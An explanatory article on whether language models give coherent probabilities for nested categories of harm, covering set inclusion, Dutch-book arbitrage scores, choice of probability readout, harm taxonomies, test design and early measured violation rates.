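# Are language models' stated probabilities for nested categories of harm consistent?

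## What does coherence require of probabilities for nested harms?

A set of stated probabilities is coherent if at least one probability distribution agrees with all of them. One can check this before the outcome is known, because it depends only on how the probabilities fit together. The classical argument for coherence is that a person who bets at incoherent probabilities risks losing money whatever the outcome, through a set of bets called a Dutch book. Many people now get probabilities from language models, and Andrews and Sarkar note in *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) that these users may trust, without thinking about it, that the forecasts come from a coherent model of the world.

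This kind of check is simple to apply to harms because many categories of harm are nested, meaning that every case of the narrower category is also a case of the broader one. Suppose a user asks for help with a network-scanning tool, a program that lists the machines on a network and the services they run. Administrators and intruders both use such tools every day. Someone then asks a language model how likely this one request is to contribute to each of four harms within a year. The figures in this example are invented.

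| Harm within a year | Stated probability | As a share of the line above |
|---|---|---|
| Any crime | 2% | – |
| A cybercrime | 1% | one half |
| A ransomware attack (criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment) | 0.5% | one half |
| A ransomware attack on a hospital | 1% | two |

The last two lines cannot both be right. A ransomware attack on a hospital is one kind of ransomware attack, so it cannot be twice as probable as a ransomware attack on any target. The right-hand column gives the conditional share, which is the probability that a case in the broader category also belongs to the narrower one. A share of two is impossible, because it would mean that 200% of ransomware attacks hit hospitals.

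The four categories form six pairs, and the other five pass. One passes only as a tie, with "a cybercrime" and "a ransomware attack on a hospital" both at 1%. Coherence allows this, but taken literally it means the request could contribute to no cybercrime except hospital ransomware. A tie like this may be a sign that the model's answer did not depend on the scope of the question.

### The rule and its proof

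Call the narrower category A and the broader one B. The proof takes two lines:

The cases of B are those in A together with those in B but outside A, and no case is in both groups.

So P(B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) ≥ P(A), because no probability is below zero.

This is the rule of set inclusion, which some papers call monotonicity. A pair of answers violates it if the narrower category gets the higher number. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, also derive the rule from the standard axioms, but they use a strict inequality, so a tie counts as a failure. They can do this because they built their pairs so that the broader claim always includes a possibility, with a probability above zero, that the narrower one excludes. For example, one claim gives left-handed people a higher average IQ than right-handed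 people, and the broader one also allows the averages to be equal. For rare harms the strict version seems too severe, because a model that answers in whole percentages will write 1% for both 0.6% and 0.9%, and the tie then comes from rounding.

For a single chain of nested categories, coherence requires only that no category be more probable than the one containing it. The differences between neighbouring lines of the table give the probabilities of the layers in between. Crimes that are not cybercrimes get 1%, cybercrimes other than ransomware get 0.5%, ransomware attacks on anyone but a hospital get minus 0.5%, and hospital attacks get 1%. The third layer is negative because hospital attacks were given a higher probability than all ransomware attacks together. If the probabilities had never risen down the table, every layer would have been zero or more, and the layers, with 98% for no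 crime at all, would have formed a proper distribution.

A bettor could exploit the same fault for a guaranteed profit. At the model's own prices, the bettor buys a half-cent ticket from it that pays a dollar if a ransomware attack follows, and sells it a one-cent ticket that pays a dollar if a hospital attack follows. Whenever the bettor has to pay out a dollar, the other ticket brings one in, so the bettor always keeps at least half a cent. Researchers use this arbitrage profit, the gain per unit staked that a bettor could guarantee, to score incoherence.

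Set inclusion requires that no sub-category be more probable than the category containing it. Coherence also requires additivity, which means that the probabilities of mutually exclusive sub-categories that together cover a category must sum to the category's own probability. Suppose a model gives any crime a probability of 2%, cybercrime 1.5% and all other crime 1.5%. Neither part exceeds the whole, but the parts sum to 3%, which violates additivity. By the same rule, describing a category by listing its sub-categories, known as unpacking, should not change its probability.

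Set inclusion determines only the direction in which a probability may move when the category, period or threshold changes. Scope sensitivity is how far it moves. For rare harms, researchers often measure this change in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), because a step from 1% to 2% is much larger on that scale (about 0.70) than a step from 50% to 51% (0.04).

### Which number is the model's probability?

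A verbalised probability is one that a model writes in its answer. Freedman and Toni asked for a score between 0% and 100% on whether a claim about the world was true, and averaged five replies because they vary from run to run. Much of the research on "confidence" in language models instead studies how likely the model's own answer to a question is to be right. The chance of a ransomware attack is a probability about the world, so applying results on confidence to it requires some caution.

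Words such as "unlikely" are a poor substitute for numbers. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to convert eleven probability expressions into numbers. The models ranked the expressions in the usual order, but on average they put "possible" at about 51%, while people put it at about 37%. Also, if a model called both a cybercrime and a ransomware attack "unlikely", nobody could tell which it considered more likely.

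A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that might come next. A researcher with access to these token probabilities can ask a yes/no question and read off the probability of "yes" without the model writing a number. The results can be quite different from the probabilities the same model verbalises. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B whether a label fitted a passage of text and, separately, whether it did not. The probabilities of "yes" to the two questions should sum to one. Over 480 such pairs, the sums differed from one by an average of 0.293 for token probabilities and 0.122 for verbalised ones. The token sums were mostly too low, while the verbalised sums were slightly too high. These questions were about classifying text, not forecasting harm, but the conclusion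 that an LLM "has no single probability for an answer" is general. Anyone who reports that a model is incoherent therefore has to state which kind of probability they measured.

Some methods combine stated numbers with token probabilities. Freedman and Toni also took the likeliest number tokens at the point where the model was about to write its score and averaged them, weighted by their probabilities. In one of their examples, 95 had a probability of 0.803, 90 had 0.179, and three other numbers shared the rest, giving an average of 94. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes the same kind of average, on the grounds that the written digit leaves out what the model computed about the alternatives. Such an average still measures the number the model was going to write, which differs from the probability of "yes" and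 from the probability of the words in an answer. The probability of an answer's words seems to have little to do with stated confidence. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), token probabilities over the answer explained only 4.9% of the variation in the confidence that the model stated for it.

Researchers have not settled which readout deserves more trust. Earlier comparisons reached opposite conclusions, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that which readout performs better can change with the measurement method, even for identical answers.

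A safety classifier's score is the number most likely to be mistaken for a forecast of harm. Such a classifier, or guard model, labels a prompt or a reply as safe or unsafe. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) explains that the score is a token probability, computed from the model's raw outputs for the label tokens. It is the probability that the text belongs in the unsafe class, and it doesn't measure whether anyone will later be harmed or how badly. Google's *Safety settings*, a page of instructions for its Gemini models, gives an example of how probability and severity can differ. "The robot punched me" may be more likely to be unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", but a reader may find the second more severe. The *Safety and content filters* in Google's cloud service therefore give separate scores for probability and severity. A guard score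 of 30% for the scanning request would not contradict a forecast of 2% for any crime, because the two figures are probabilities of different events.

### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a calibrated model assigns a probability of 2% to many events, about 2% of them should happen. Accuracy is how closely individual predictions match what happened. For a classifier, it usually means the share of cases classified correctly. For forecasts, a common measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

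Calibration does not guarantee coherence, because it averages over cases while coherence has to hold within each one. Suppose a model assesses 200 requests, 100 from hobbyists and 100 from anonymous accounts. It gives every request a 2% chance of contributing to a ransomware attack. For cybercrime of any kind, it gives the hobbyists' requests 1% and the anonymous requests 5%. Over the next year, four anonymous requests contribute to ransomware attacks, and one more anonymous request and one hobbyist's request contribute to other cybercrimes. The model's probabilities are calibrated, since they match the frequencies of 4 in 200, 1 in 100 and 5 in 100. But they are incoherent for every hobbyist's request, because the model rates ransomware at 2% and cybercrime, which includes ransomware, at only 1%.

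It is easier for a model to be coherent without being calibrated. A model that answers 80%, 40%, 20% and 10% to the four questions about the scanner, for every user who asks, follows the rules of probability. But its estimates are far too high, unless network scanning is harmful much more often than it seems.

A forecaster can also be coherent and calibrated but of little use. If 2% of all requests contribute to a crime, and half of those to a cybercrime, a forecaster that answers 2% and 1% for every request meets both standards without distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones. A model can also classify requests well but give unreliable probabilities. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guard models and found that two of the strongest classifiers, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, gave less reliable confidence figures than their classification performance would suggest.

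The three properties are related, however. If two answers violate set inclusion, at least one of them must differ from the true probability. *Latent Coherence* (2026) offers some evidence that this connection matters in practice. It tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability, by which an event's probability must equal the average of its probabilities under each possible circumstance, weighted by how likely each circumstance is. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold across the models, and persistent incoherence on an item was a sign of inaccurate answers. The test concerned circumstances inferred from context, so results for nested harms may differ.

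### How harms nest

Type of harm is the obvious way to narrow a category, but there are at least five others.

| What narrows | Broader | Narrower |
|---|---|---|
| Type | A cybercrime | A ransomware attack |
| Severity threshold | An attack with at least 1 death | An attack with at least 100 deaths |
| Period | Within five years | Within one year |
| Victim or actor | A ransomware attack on anyone | A ransomware attack on a hospital |
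| Number of cases | At least one attack | At least ten attacks |
| Added steps | The request contributes to a ransomware attack | The user maps a hospital's network, sells the access, and the buyer locks the records for ransom |

All six have the same logical form. *JevBench* (2026), a set of coherence tests for models that return probabilities, states this form for any chain of claims in which each one entails the next. Typically, each claim has a stricter threshold than the next or a stronger quantifier ("all" in place of "some").

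Added steps need the most care, because the extra detail can make a story seem more plausible but cannot raise its probability. *JevBench* includes the rule that a conjunction is at most as probable as its least probable part. If the model gives 5% to the user selling access, a coherent probability for the whole story in the last row is at most 5%, however natural the other steps sound.

Sometimes two of these dimensions change at once, one making the event narrower and the other making it broader. "At least 100 deaths within five years" has a higher threshold than "at least one death within one year", but also a longer period. Neither event contains the other, so set inclusion doesn't determine which should have the higher probability.

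### When the nesting is only apparent

Published lists of harms are a possible source of such questions. One of the most detailed is the taxonomy in *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that measures how often models refuse risky requests. The taxonomy draws on 8 government regulations and 16 company policies and has four tiers, running from 4 broad classes through 16 and 45 groups to 314 specific risks. These tiers are used to organize rules and test prompts, and they are an unreliable guide to which events contain which.

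"Malware" and "network intrusion" are under Security Risks, within the top-level class of system and operational risks. "Criminal Activities", which includes illegal drugs and human trafficking, is in a different top-level class, for legal and rights-related risks. A model that follows the tree could therefore give malware a higher probability than criminal activities without contradiction, but a model that reads the words in their everyday sense could not, at least for malware used illegally. The taxonomy doesn't settle which reading is right, since one entry under Criminal Activities covers furthering anything that violates "any applicable law". Similarly, "spear phishing" is a security risk, while "phishing/catfishing" is a form of fraud under societal risks, so a kind of phishing is outside the branch that contains phishing. Even within one branch, a subcategory is not always a subset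 of its parent. Spam is listed under fraud, but plenty of spam is honest advertising.

Severity scales, by contrast, use exclusive bands. For a survey on AI risks, MIT FutureTech, a research group, asked experts to divide 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Measured by deaths, "substantial" means 1 to 99, "severe" means up to a million, and "catastrophic" means more than that. An expert can coherently give "severe" more points than "substantial". Adding the bands from the most severe down gives probabilities for nested thresholds. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* does this with an example of 30% substantial, 15% severe and 5% catastrophic, which makes 50% for "substantial or worse". The same figures give 20% for "severe or worse" and 5% for "catastrophic", and these totals can never rise as the threshold becomes more severe.

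The wording of each level also matters. A financial loss of $100 million is enough to count as "severe", so "severe or worse" is a broader event than "at least 100 deaths". In the financial column, "severe" ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" begins at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits neither level.

Categories that classify an event only by its main feature do not nest, even when their names suggest they do. For example, a ransomware attack on a hospital in which patients die involves extortion, but an analyst who files each incident under its main harm would put it under physical injury rather than "incidents of mainly financial harm". The harm from ransomware in general may still be mostly financial. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates each incident on 13 types of harm, so one incident can count under several types, and the counts need not sum to the number of incidents. Its lowest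 level, "negligible", is wider than its name suggests because it includes incidents with no reported harm of that type.

Two figures can also have different denominators. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. The category that sounds narrower has a figure three times as large, but that figure is a share of users, and a user who sends hundreds of messages in a week needs only one such conversation to count. The denominator also changes the figure within a single category. OpenAI estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. Time periods can also fail to nest.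 "Within a year" is inside "within five years" only if both start on the same day, and "in 2028" is not inside "within a year" of a date in 2026.

Answers to conditional questions are the easiest to mistake for violations. In the scanner example, a model might answer 20% when asked how likely a hospital is to be the target if the request does contribute to a ransomware attack. That is far above the 0.5% for ransomware, but the two are consistent because multiplying them gives 0.1% for a ransomware attack on a hospital, which is below 0.5%. A question can be conditional without the word "if". A multiple-choice question asks for probabilities given that one of the listed options is correct, while a yes/no question leaves every possibility open. A model can therefore put 60% on ransomware in a list of three cybercrimes and still consistently put the chance of any cybercrime at 1%.

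## How is consistency across nested categories tested and scored?

Researchers test a model for consistency by writing questions about nested events, where one necessarily includes the other, asking the model for the probability of each, and comparing the numbers. They have done this with stock returns, political and economic forecasts, and general claims about the world. The same method works for harms, though a model may refuse some of the questions or interpret one category as excluding another.

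### Writing the chain and checking containment

The questions in a chain should differ only in the category. For the scanning tool, every question should describe the request in the same words and cover the same year. The introduction should also stay the same, because it can affect coherence. Andrews and Sarkar asked for the probability that a stock's return would fall in a given range, and found that next-day forecasts were more coherent when the introduction mentioned the next three days than when it mentioned the next two.

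Numerical thresholds make containment easy to check. Andrews and Sarkar divided the range of returns into four bins and asked about all 14 events that can be built from them, so one event contains another if it includes all of the other's bins. Similarly, "at least 100 deaths" falls within "at least 1 death."

Categories described in words need more care. Freedman and Toni had GPT-4o write a narrower and a broader version of each of 517 claims, and checked the results by hand. They also looked for narrowings that were valid but useless. For example, one could narrow a claim about left-handed people's IQ by adding that they are more than twice as tall as right-handed people. Nearly any model would give the narrower claim a probability close to zero, so the pair would test very little.

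In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to write related questions and a further call to a language model to reject any set that lacked the intended logical relation. Each question has a title, a date and a paragraph of resolution criteria defining what counts as "yes". The criteria have to nest, and titles can mislead. In one sample record, the title is about SpaceX landing people on Mars "before 2030", but under the criteria a landing up to 31 December 2030 counts.

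A question about harm could easily have a similar flaw. Suppose the criteria for "a ransomware attack" require that the victim pays, while those for "a ransomware attack on a hospital" require only that the files are locked. An attack on a hospital that refuses to pay would then meet the narrower question's criteria but not the broader one's, so a model would not be wrong to give the hospital question the higher probability.

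### Collecting the answers

Each question gets its own session, so the model can't see the other questions or its answers to them. Andrews and Sarkar chose this because it resembles ordinary use, where different people ask different questions with no shared context. *Latent Coherence* also uses a separate call for each question.

Because a model's answers can vary between runs, researchers repeat each question, and the result depends on whether they average the answers before or after scoring them. Suppose a model gives ransomware 0.5% and hospital ransomware 1% on one run, and the reverse on the next. If researchers score each run separately, the model violates set inclusion half the time. If they average first, both categories get 0.75% and there is no violation. Freedman and Toni averaged five replies before comparing them, while Andrews and Sarkar scored each of five runs separately and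 averaged the scores. Scoring first seems better for judging what a single user would receive.

Asking a question repeatedly in the same words shows only how much a model's answers vary under that wording. A model may give the same number five times and a different one when the question changes from "What is the probability that" to "How likely is it that". *Latent Coherence* therefore asks some of its questions in three wordings.

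The next step is to extract the number from the reply. Andrews and Sarkar required a data field containing a number between 0 and 1 with four decimal places. *Latent Coherence* accepted free text and used the last line if it contained only a probability, then the first line if it did, then a number after "answer is", and otherwise the last number in the reply. These rules changed 125 of the values recorded during the runs for Claude Haiku 5.5 and four for another model. The unit also matters for rare harms, because "0.5" could mean half a percent or fifty percent.

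Testers should also request enough decimal places that rounding doesn't create ties. But rounding alone can't cause a violation, because a larger number never rounds to less than a smaller one.

Refusals are a bigger problem for questions about harms than for questions about stock returns. Andrews and Sarkar resent a query whenever the model refused or gave a malformed reply. For their main model, 4,114 of 345,500 requests needed at least one retry, and they traced all the failures to technical causes such as rate limits. A model might well refuse a question about attacks on hospitals more often than one about crime in general. If it refuses nine times and answers on the tenth, the number obtained by retrying may be quite atypical.

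It is better to record a refusal as missing data than as zero, and to report how many refusals occurred in each category. If refusals were entered as zero, a refusal on the narrower question would always pass, and a refusal on the broader one would usually count as a violation. The researcher can calculate the violation rate twice, once as if every incomplete pair had passed and once as if every one had failed. If the two rates are far apart, the result depends too much on the refusals to support a firm conclusion.

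### What asking everything together would measure

A researcher could ask about each category in a separate chat or put the whole chain of nested categories into one chat. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tried both with forecasting questions about politics, economics, technology and society. Separate chats test whether one probability distribution could underlie all of a model's answers, while a single chat tests the weaker hypothesis that the model stays consistent when its earlier answers are in the conversation.

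Violations became much rarer when the questions were asked in a single chat, but a model can pass this test without having stable estimates. If it has given 0.5% for a ransomware attack, it only has to give a smaller number for a ransomware attack on a hospital, which is a special case. It could have started with 5% and been just as consistent. Good results in one chat therefore show that a model can apply the rule, but not that a user who asks a single question will get a number consistent with the answers other users receive.

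The joint format also requires control over question order, because a list that runs from broad to narrow can lead a model to give falling numbers regardless of the content. Andrews and Sarkar shuffled the events in their grouped prompts for each case.

### Does "cybercrime" mean "other cybercrime"?

A sceptic may object that some apparent violations are only misunderstandings. On a form with boxes for "ransomware attack" and "cybercrime", most people would take the second box to mean every other cybercrime. If the model read the questions about the scanner the same way, its answers of 1% for a ransomware attack on a hospital and 0.5% for a ransomware attack on anyone else are consistent, and the researcher's wording is at fault.

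The objection is strongest when the categories appear side by side. In separate sessions, the prompt asks about "a ransomware attack" without mentioning hospitals, so nothing in it suggests that attacks on hospitals are excluded. The model may still exclude them, since crime statistics often have a row for "other". Wording such as "any ransomware attack, whoever the victim is" or "any crime committed by means of a computer, of whatever kind" can largely rule out that reading.

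Writing "any cybercrime, including ransomware" would be even clearer, but naming an example can itself change the stated probability (the unpacking effect). A general phrase such as "of whatever kind" avoids this.

Some violations are hard to explain by the exclusive reading. In separate chats, Filbry and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro how likely Russia was to control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026, and it answered 60%. For at least 75% of Donbass, it answered 80%. Under the exclusive reading, "at least 70%" would have to mean "between 70% and 75%", which is not what the words mean. The same model gave an 80% probability that Nvidia's share price would close below $150 on some day in 2026, and a 90% probability that it would close below $140.

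When categories are described in words, a researcher can test the objection by asking the broader question in three separate sessions: once as originally worded, once with "whoever the victim is" added, and once about victims other than hospitals. The sceptic is right about that pair if the original wording gets about the same answer as the version without hospitals, and the inclusive wording raises the answer above the probability for hospitals. If the answer is still below the probability for hospitals under the inclusive wording, the objection fails.

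### Counting violations and ties

The simplest score is the violation rate, but it depends on what one counts as a case. In the scanner chain, one of the six pairs is in the wrong order, a rate of 17%. The rate is 33% if only the three pairs of neighbouring categories count, and 100% if the whole chain counts as a single case. Filbry and colleagues used chains of six nested events and recorded a violation if any of the 15 pairs was out of order, so their rates can't be compared with rates for single pairs.

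Chance performance differs just as much. A model that answered with random numbers would reverse about half of all pairs but order a chain of six correctly only about once in 720 attempts.

The tests also differ on ties, where a category and its subcategory get the same probability. Filbry and colleagues accept ties, as does the corresponding check by Paleka and colleagues, while Freedman and Toni use a stricter rule that counts them as failures. In the scanner chain, where "a cybercrime" and "a ransomware attack on a hospital" both have 1%, the strict rule raises the number of failed pairs from one to two. For a model that answers 1% to everything, it raises the number from none to all. Two averages of five replies are less likely to be exactly equal than two single answers, so averaging somewhat reduces the effect of the strict rule.

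The weak rule, which allows ties, is the correct one for coherence, but a model can pass it by giving the same probability to every question. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) describes this problem at the upper end of the scale, using two-step factual questions. Someone who can correctly answer "Where was the director of this film born?" must also be able to answer once told who the director is, so confidence in the answer to the full question should not exceed confidence in the answer to the second step. The model's stated confidence mostly passed this test, but only because nearly all of it was close to 100%. Measuring confidence by how often repeated answers agreed revealed many more violations. Forecasts of rare harms could cluster near zero in the same way, so it is best to report correct orderings, ties and violations separately.

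The violation rate also depends on how close the true probabilities are. Suppose a model's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five percentage points. It will reverse a pair with true probabilities of 60% and 58% about 39% of the time, but almost never reverse a pair at 60% and 30%. A test of close pairs, which Freedman and Toni preferred for good reason, will therefore give the same model a higher rate than a test of distant pairs. Rates for two sets of harms can be compared only if their conditional shares are similar.

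### How large is a violation?

Filbry and colleagues deliberately record only whether a violation occurs. They argue that all violations are equally serious, because a bettor who can guarantee any profit can multiply the stakes and guarantee as much as they like. That is correct if stakes are unlimited. But this scoring treats a reversal of a tenth of a point the same as the 20-point reversal over Donbass, and a user of the forecasts would care about the difference.

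Matta and colleagues measure the size of an inconsistency as the number of percentage points by which the narrower category's probability exceeds the broader one's, or zero if it doesn't. Another measure is the difference in log-odds, which is 0.70 for the scanner pair but only 0.02 when the narrower category is given 50.5% and the broader one 50%, although the gap is half a percentage point in both cases.

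Arbitrage profit expresses the size as money. Andrews and Sarkar define it for any set of events, nested or not. First one lists the possible outcomes in enough detail to decide every event. For the pair in the scanner example there are three: a hospital attack, a ransomware attack on someone else only, and no ransomware attack. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't, and let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i. A bettor places a stake sᵢ on each event at the price pᵢ, with a negative stake meaning a bet against it. The bettor's gain in outcome j is the sum of sᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) over all events. The arbitrage profit is the largest t for which some set of stakes satisfies two conditions:

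Σᵢ sᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ≥ t for every outcome j

Σᵢ |sᵢ| ≤ 1

The first condition means that the bettor gains at least t whatever happens. The second caps the total stake at one unit, since otherwise the profit could grow without limit. Once each stake is split into a bet for and a bet against, the quantity to maximise and all the conditions are linear, so this is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

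For a nested pair, one can work out the bettor's stakes by hand. If a model assigns probability a to the narrower event A and a lower probability b to the broader event B, the bettor stakes one half against A and one half on B.

| Outcome | Gain from the bet against A | Gain from the bet on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A happens, and so B does too | −(1 − a)/2 | (1 − b)/2 | (a − b)/2 |
| B happens without A | a/2 | (1 − b)/2 | (a − b)/2 + 1/2 |
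| Neither happens | a/2 | −b/2 | (a − b)/2 |

The bettor is guaranteed a gain of at least (a − b)/2, and no other stakes can guarantee more. If each event had a true probability of (a + b)/2, halfway between the two prices, each price would be off by (a − b)/2, so a bettor with one unit to stake could gain at most that much on average. A guaranteed gain can't be larger than the average gain.

By the same argument, the score also measures how far the forecasts are from being coherent. Andrews and Sarkar prove that, for any set of events, the arbitrage profit equals the smallest correction that would make the forecasts coherent, where the size of a correction is the largest change to any single probability. For a nested pair, the smallest correction moves both probabilities to their midpoint, changing each by (a − b)/2.

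In the scanner example, a is 0.01 and b is 0.005, so the arbitrage profit is 0.0025. This matches the guaranteed half cent on two one-dollar tickets, which is a quarter of a cent per dollar staked. The other two categories in the chain don't change the result. For any single chain, the arbitrage profit is half the largest reversal between any two categories, so a chain with one reversed pair can score the same as a chain with five.

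The linear program also detects violations of additivity, which comparing pairs of events would miss. In one example from Andrews and Sarkar, a model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to the combined range. The two parts sum to 0.7833, and a bettor who spreads the stake over all three events gains a third of the difference, about 0.011. Adding events to a test can raise the arbitrage profit but never lower it, so scores are comparable only if the models answered the same questions.

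### Why the scores are so small for rare harms

An arbitrage profit as small as 0.0025 can come from a large relative error. In the scanner example, the model rated a special case twice as likely as the category containing it, yet the profit is close to the average of 0.0021 that Andrews and Sarkar measured for the most coherent of their 15 models. An insurer who set premiums in proportion to these probabilities would charge twice as much to cover ransomware attacks on hospitals alone as to cover all ransomware attacks.

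If a is the probability a model gives the narrower category and b is the probability it gives the broader one, an inconsistency score of (a − b)/2 can't exceed a/2. When the model gives ransomware attacks on hospitals 1%, the score can't exceed 0.005, even if the model gives ransomware attacks in general 0%. For events near 50%, the score reaches 0.005 when the narrower category is rated just one percentage point above the broader one. Errors about rare harms would therefore hardly affect the average score over a mixed set of questions.

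### Scores with a tolerance for noise

Paleka and colleagues include set inclusion among their ten checks, under the name "Consequence". They measure the size of a violation in two ways. They wanted scores that ignore small fluctuations, pointing out that nobody should reject an election model for giving a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next.

Their arbitrage metric has the same purpose as Andrews and Sarkar's but uses a different kind of market, in which the bettor trades with a market maker who changes the price as the bettor buys or sells. Moving the price of an event from p to p′ earns the bettor log p′ − log p if the event happens, and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't. Because the price moves against the bettor, the profit stays finite without a limit on the stakes.

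Paleka and colleagues find the best trade for Consequence numerically, but for a pair in the wrong order there is a shortcut. The bettor moves both events to one common price between a and b, as if they were two wordings of the same event. The outcome in which only the broader event happens can be ignored, since the bettor gains on both trades there. What remains is their formula for paraphrases:

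profit = −2 log[√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b))]

For the scanner pair, this gives about 0.0009, which passes because the check fails only at 0.01 or more. That threshold was chosen to match a forecaster whose probabilities of each of the two main parties winning a US presidential election add up to 110%.

The frequentist metric starts from an idealised forecaster who simulates the world 400 times and reports how often an event occurred. Such a forecaster makes random errors, and the metric compares the violation with their expected size:

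v = (a − b) / √[a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001]

If a is no larger than b, the score is zero. The 0.001 prevents division by zero when a forecaster is certain. The check fails if v exceeds 0.129, which is 2.58 standard deviations for 400 simulations. The scanner pair scores about 0.04 and passes, because 1% and 0.5% correspond to four and two occurrences in 400 simulations, and a difference of two could easily be chance. This reasoning assumes a fresh set of simulations for each question, since a forecaster who used the same 400 for both could never count more hospital attacks than ransomware attacks.

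The next table compares the measures on four pairs. The last pair is Gemini's answer about Donbass, and the others are invented.

| Narrower / broader | Points | Log-odds | Profit, Andrews and Sarkar | Profit, Paleka and colleagues | Frequentist metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% / 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.0025 | 0.0009 | 0.04 |
| 50.5% / 50% | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.0025 | 0.00003 | 0.007 |
| 10% / 5% | 5 | 0.75 | 0.025 | 0.0093 | 0.13 |
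| 80% / 60% | 20 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.049 | 0.32 |

The simpler profit can't distinguish the scanner pair from the pair near 50%, but both metrics from Paleka and colleagues score the scanner pair as worse. They still give little weight to ratios between small probabilities. If a model gave 0.5% to a ransomware attack, it would have to give about 2.9% to one on a hospital, nearly six times as much, before the pair failed either check. A model could even give one in a million to any ransomware attack and 0.9% to one on a hospital, and pass both.

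These thresholds were reasonable for general forecasting questions, where many probabilities are moderate. For rare harms, they would hide most of the errors that matter, so the difference in log-odds is the better measure. However, tiny probabilities can produce huge differences in log-odds. If a model answers 0.001% once and 0.01% another time, the log-odds differ by 2.3, though it may not have estimated either number carefully. Log-odds are also undefined at a probability of exactly zero.

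### Separating noise from persistent inconsistency

A violation can arise because the model's estimates conflict or because the numbers it writes are unstable. Matta and colleagues make a similar distinction, and argue that violations can be attributed more clearly to the model itself if rewording the question doesn't change its numbers. *Latent Coherence* expresses this idea as a formula.

The test there concerns two probabilities that should be equal, and r is the gap between them in log-odds. For question i in wording k, the formula treats the gap as a lasting part and a random part, rᵢₖ = μᵢ + eᵢₖ. With n questions in three wordings each, the calculation has two steps:

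σ² = the average over questions of the variance of rᵢₖ across the three wordings

persistent inconsistency = √(average of r̄ᵢ² − σ²/3)

r̄ᵢ is the mean gap for question i over its three wordings. Averaging three wordings reduces the variance of the noise to a third but doesn't remove it, so even a perfectly coherent model would have mean gaps that differ from zero. Subtracting σ²/3 corrects for this. If the value under the root is negative, the formula sets it to zero.

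Two invented cases show the effect. If the gaps in the three wordings are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the mean is 0.7, the variance is 0.01, and the persistent part is about 0.70. If the gaps are 0.7, −0.1 and 0.3, the mean is 0.3, the variance is 0.16, and the persistent part is about 0.19. These estimates would be very rough with only one question, and the formula is meant for averages over many questions.

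In *Latent Coherence*, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap of 0.26, but the correction put the persistent part at 0.11 for GLM and 0.28 for Gemini. Asking the questions again in different words would cancel much of GLM's inconsistency but little of Gemini's, though the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap.

The formula needs two changes to work for nested harms. One is to keep the sign of the gap, which squaring removes. The sign matters because the broader category in a nested pair is supposed to have the higher probability. In the scanner chain, cybercrime at 1% inside any crime at 2% has a gap of −0.70, which is correct, and hospital ransomware at 1% inside ransomware at 0.5% has a gap of +0.70, which is a violation, but the squares of the two gaps are almost identical. The test for nested pairs should instead be whether the mean signed gap is above zero by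 more than noise can explain.

The other change is to use a much lower minimum probability. *Latent Coherence* replaces every answer below 1% with 1% and every answer above 99% with 99%. This mattered little in that paper because the true probabilities lay between 10% and 90%. In the scanner example, it would raise 0.5% to 1% and hide the violation by making the two answers equal. A test of rare harms needs a minimum below the smallest probability that the researcher wants to distinguish from zero.

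Even with both changes, three wordings may be too few for a noisy model. The rewording noise in *Latent Coherence* ranged from 0.16 to 0.64 in log-odds across models, so the mean of three wordings would have a standard error between 0.09 and 0.37. If the noise were similar for harms, a gap of 0.70 would be more than seven standard errors from zero for the least noisy model but less than two for the noisiest.

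## How often do models break set inclusion?

Measured failure rates range from zero to more than half. The lowest come from short invented scenarios in which the narrower question combines two events. The highest come from real forecasting questions that researchers asked in separate chats. None of the nested questions in these studies concerned a crime or the misuse of a tool, so the rates don't apply directly to harms.

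### Models from 2023 and 2024

In April 2025, Freedman and Toni published results for seven models from 2023 and 2024. They asked GPT-4o to write claims with a 10% to 90% chance of being true, including some about history and science. They used 117 of the 517 claims to choose a prompt and the other 400 to test the models, though they tested GPT-4o on only 100 to save money. A model passed a pair if it rated the narrower version of a claim as less likely than the original, or the broader version as more likely. The table gives the share of pairs each model passed when the prompt simply asked for a percentage.

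| Model | Narrower version rated lower | Broader version rated higher |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 45.2% | 51.5% |
| Gemma 2 | 61.8% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3 | 59.5% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 59.0% | 74.8% |
| Mixtral | 54.8% | 73.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.7% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4o | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| Average | 58.4% | 71.8% |

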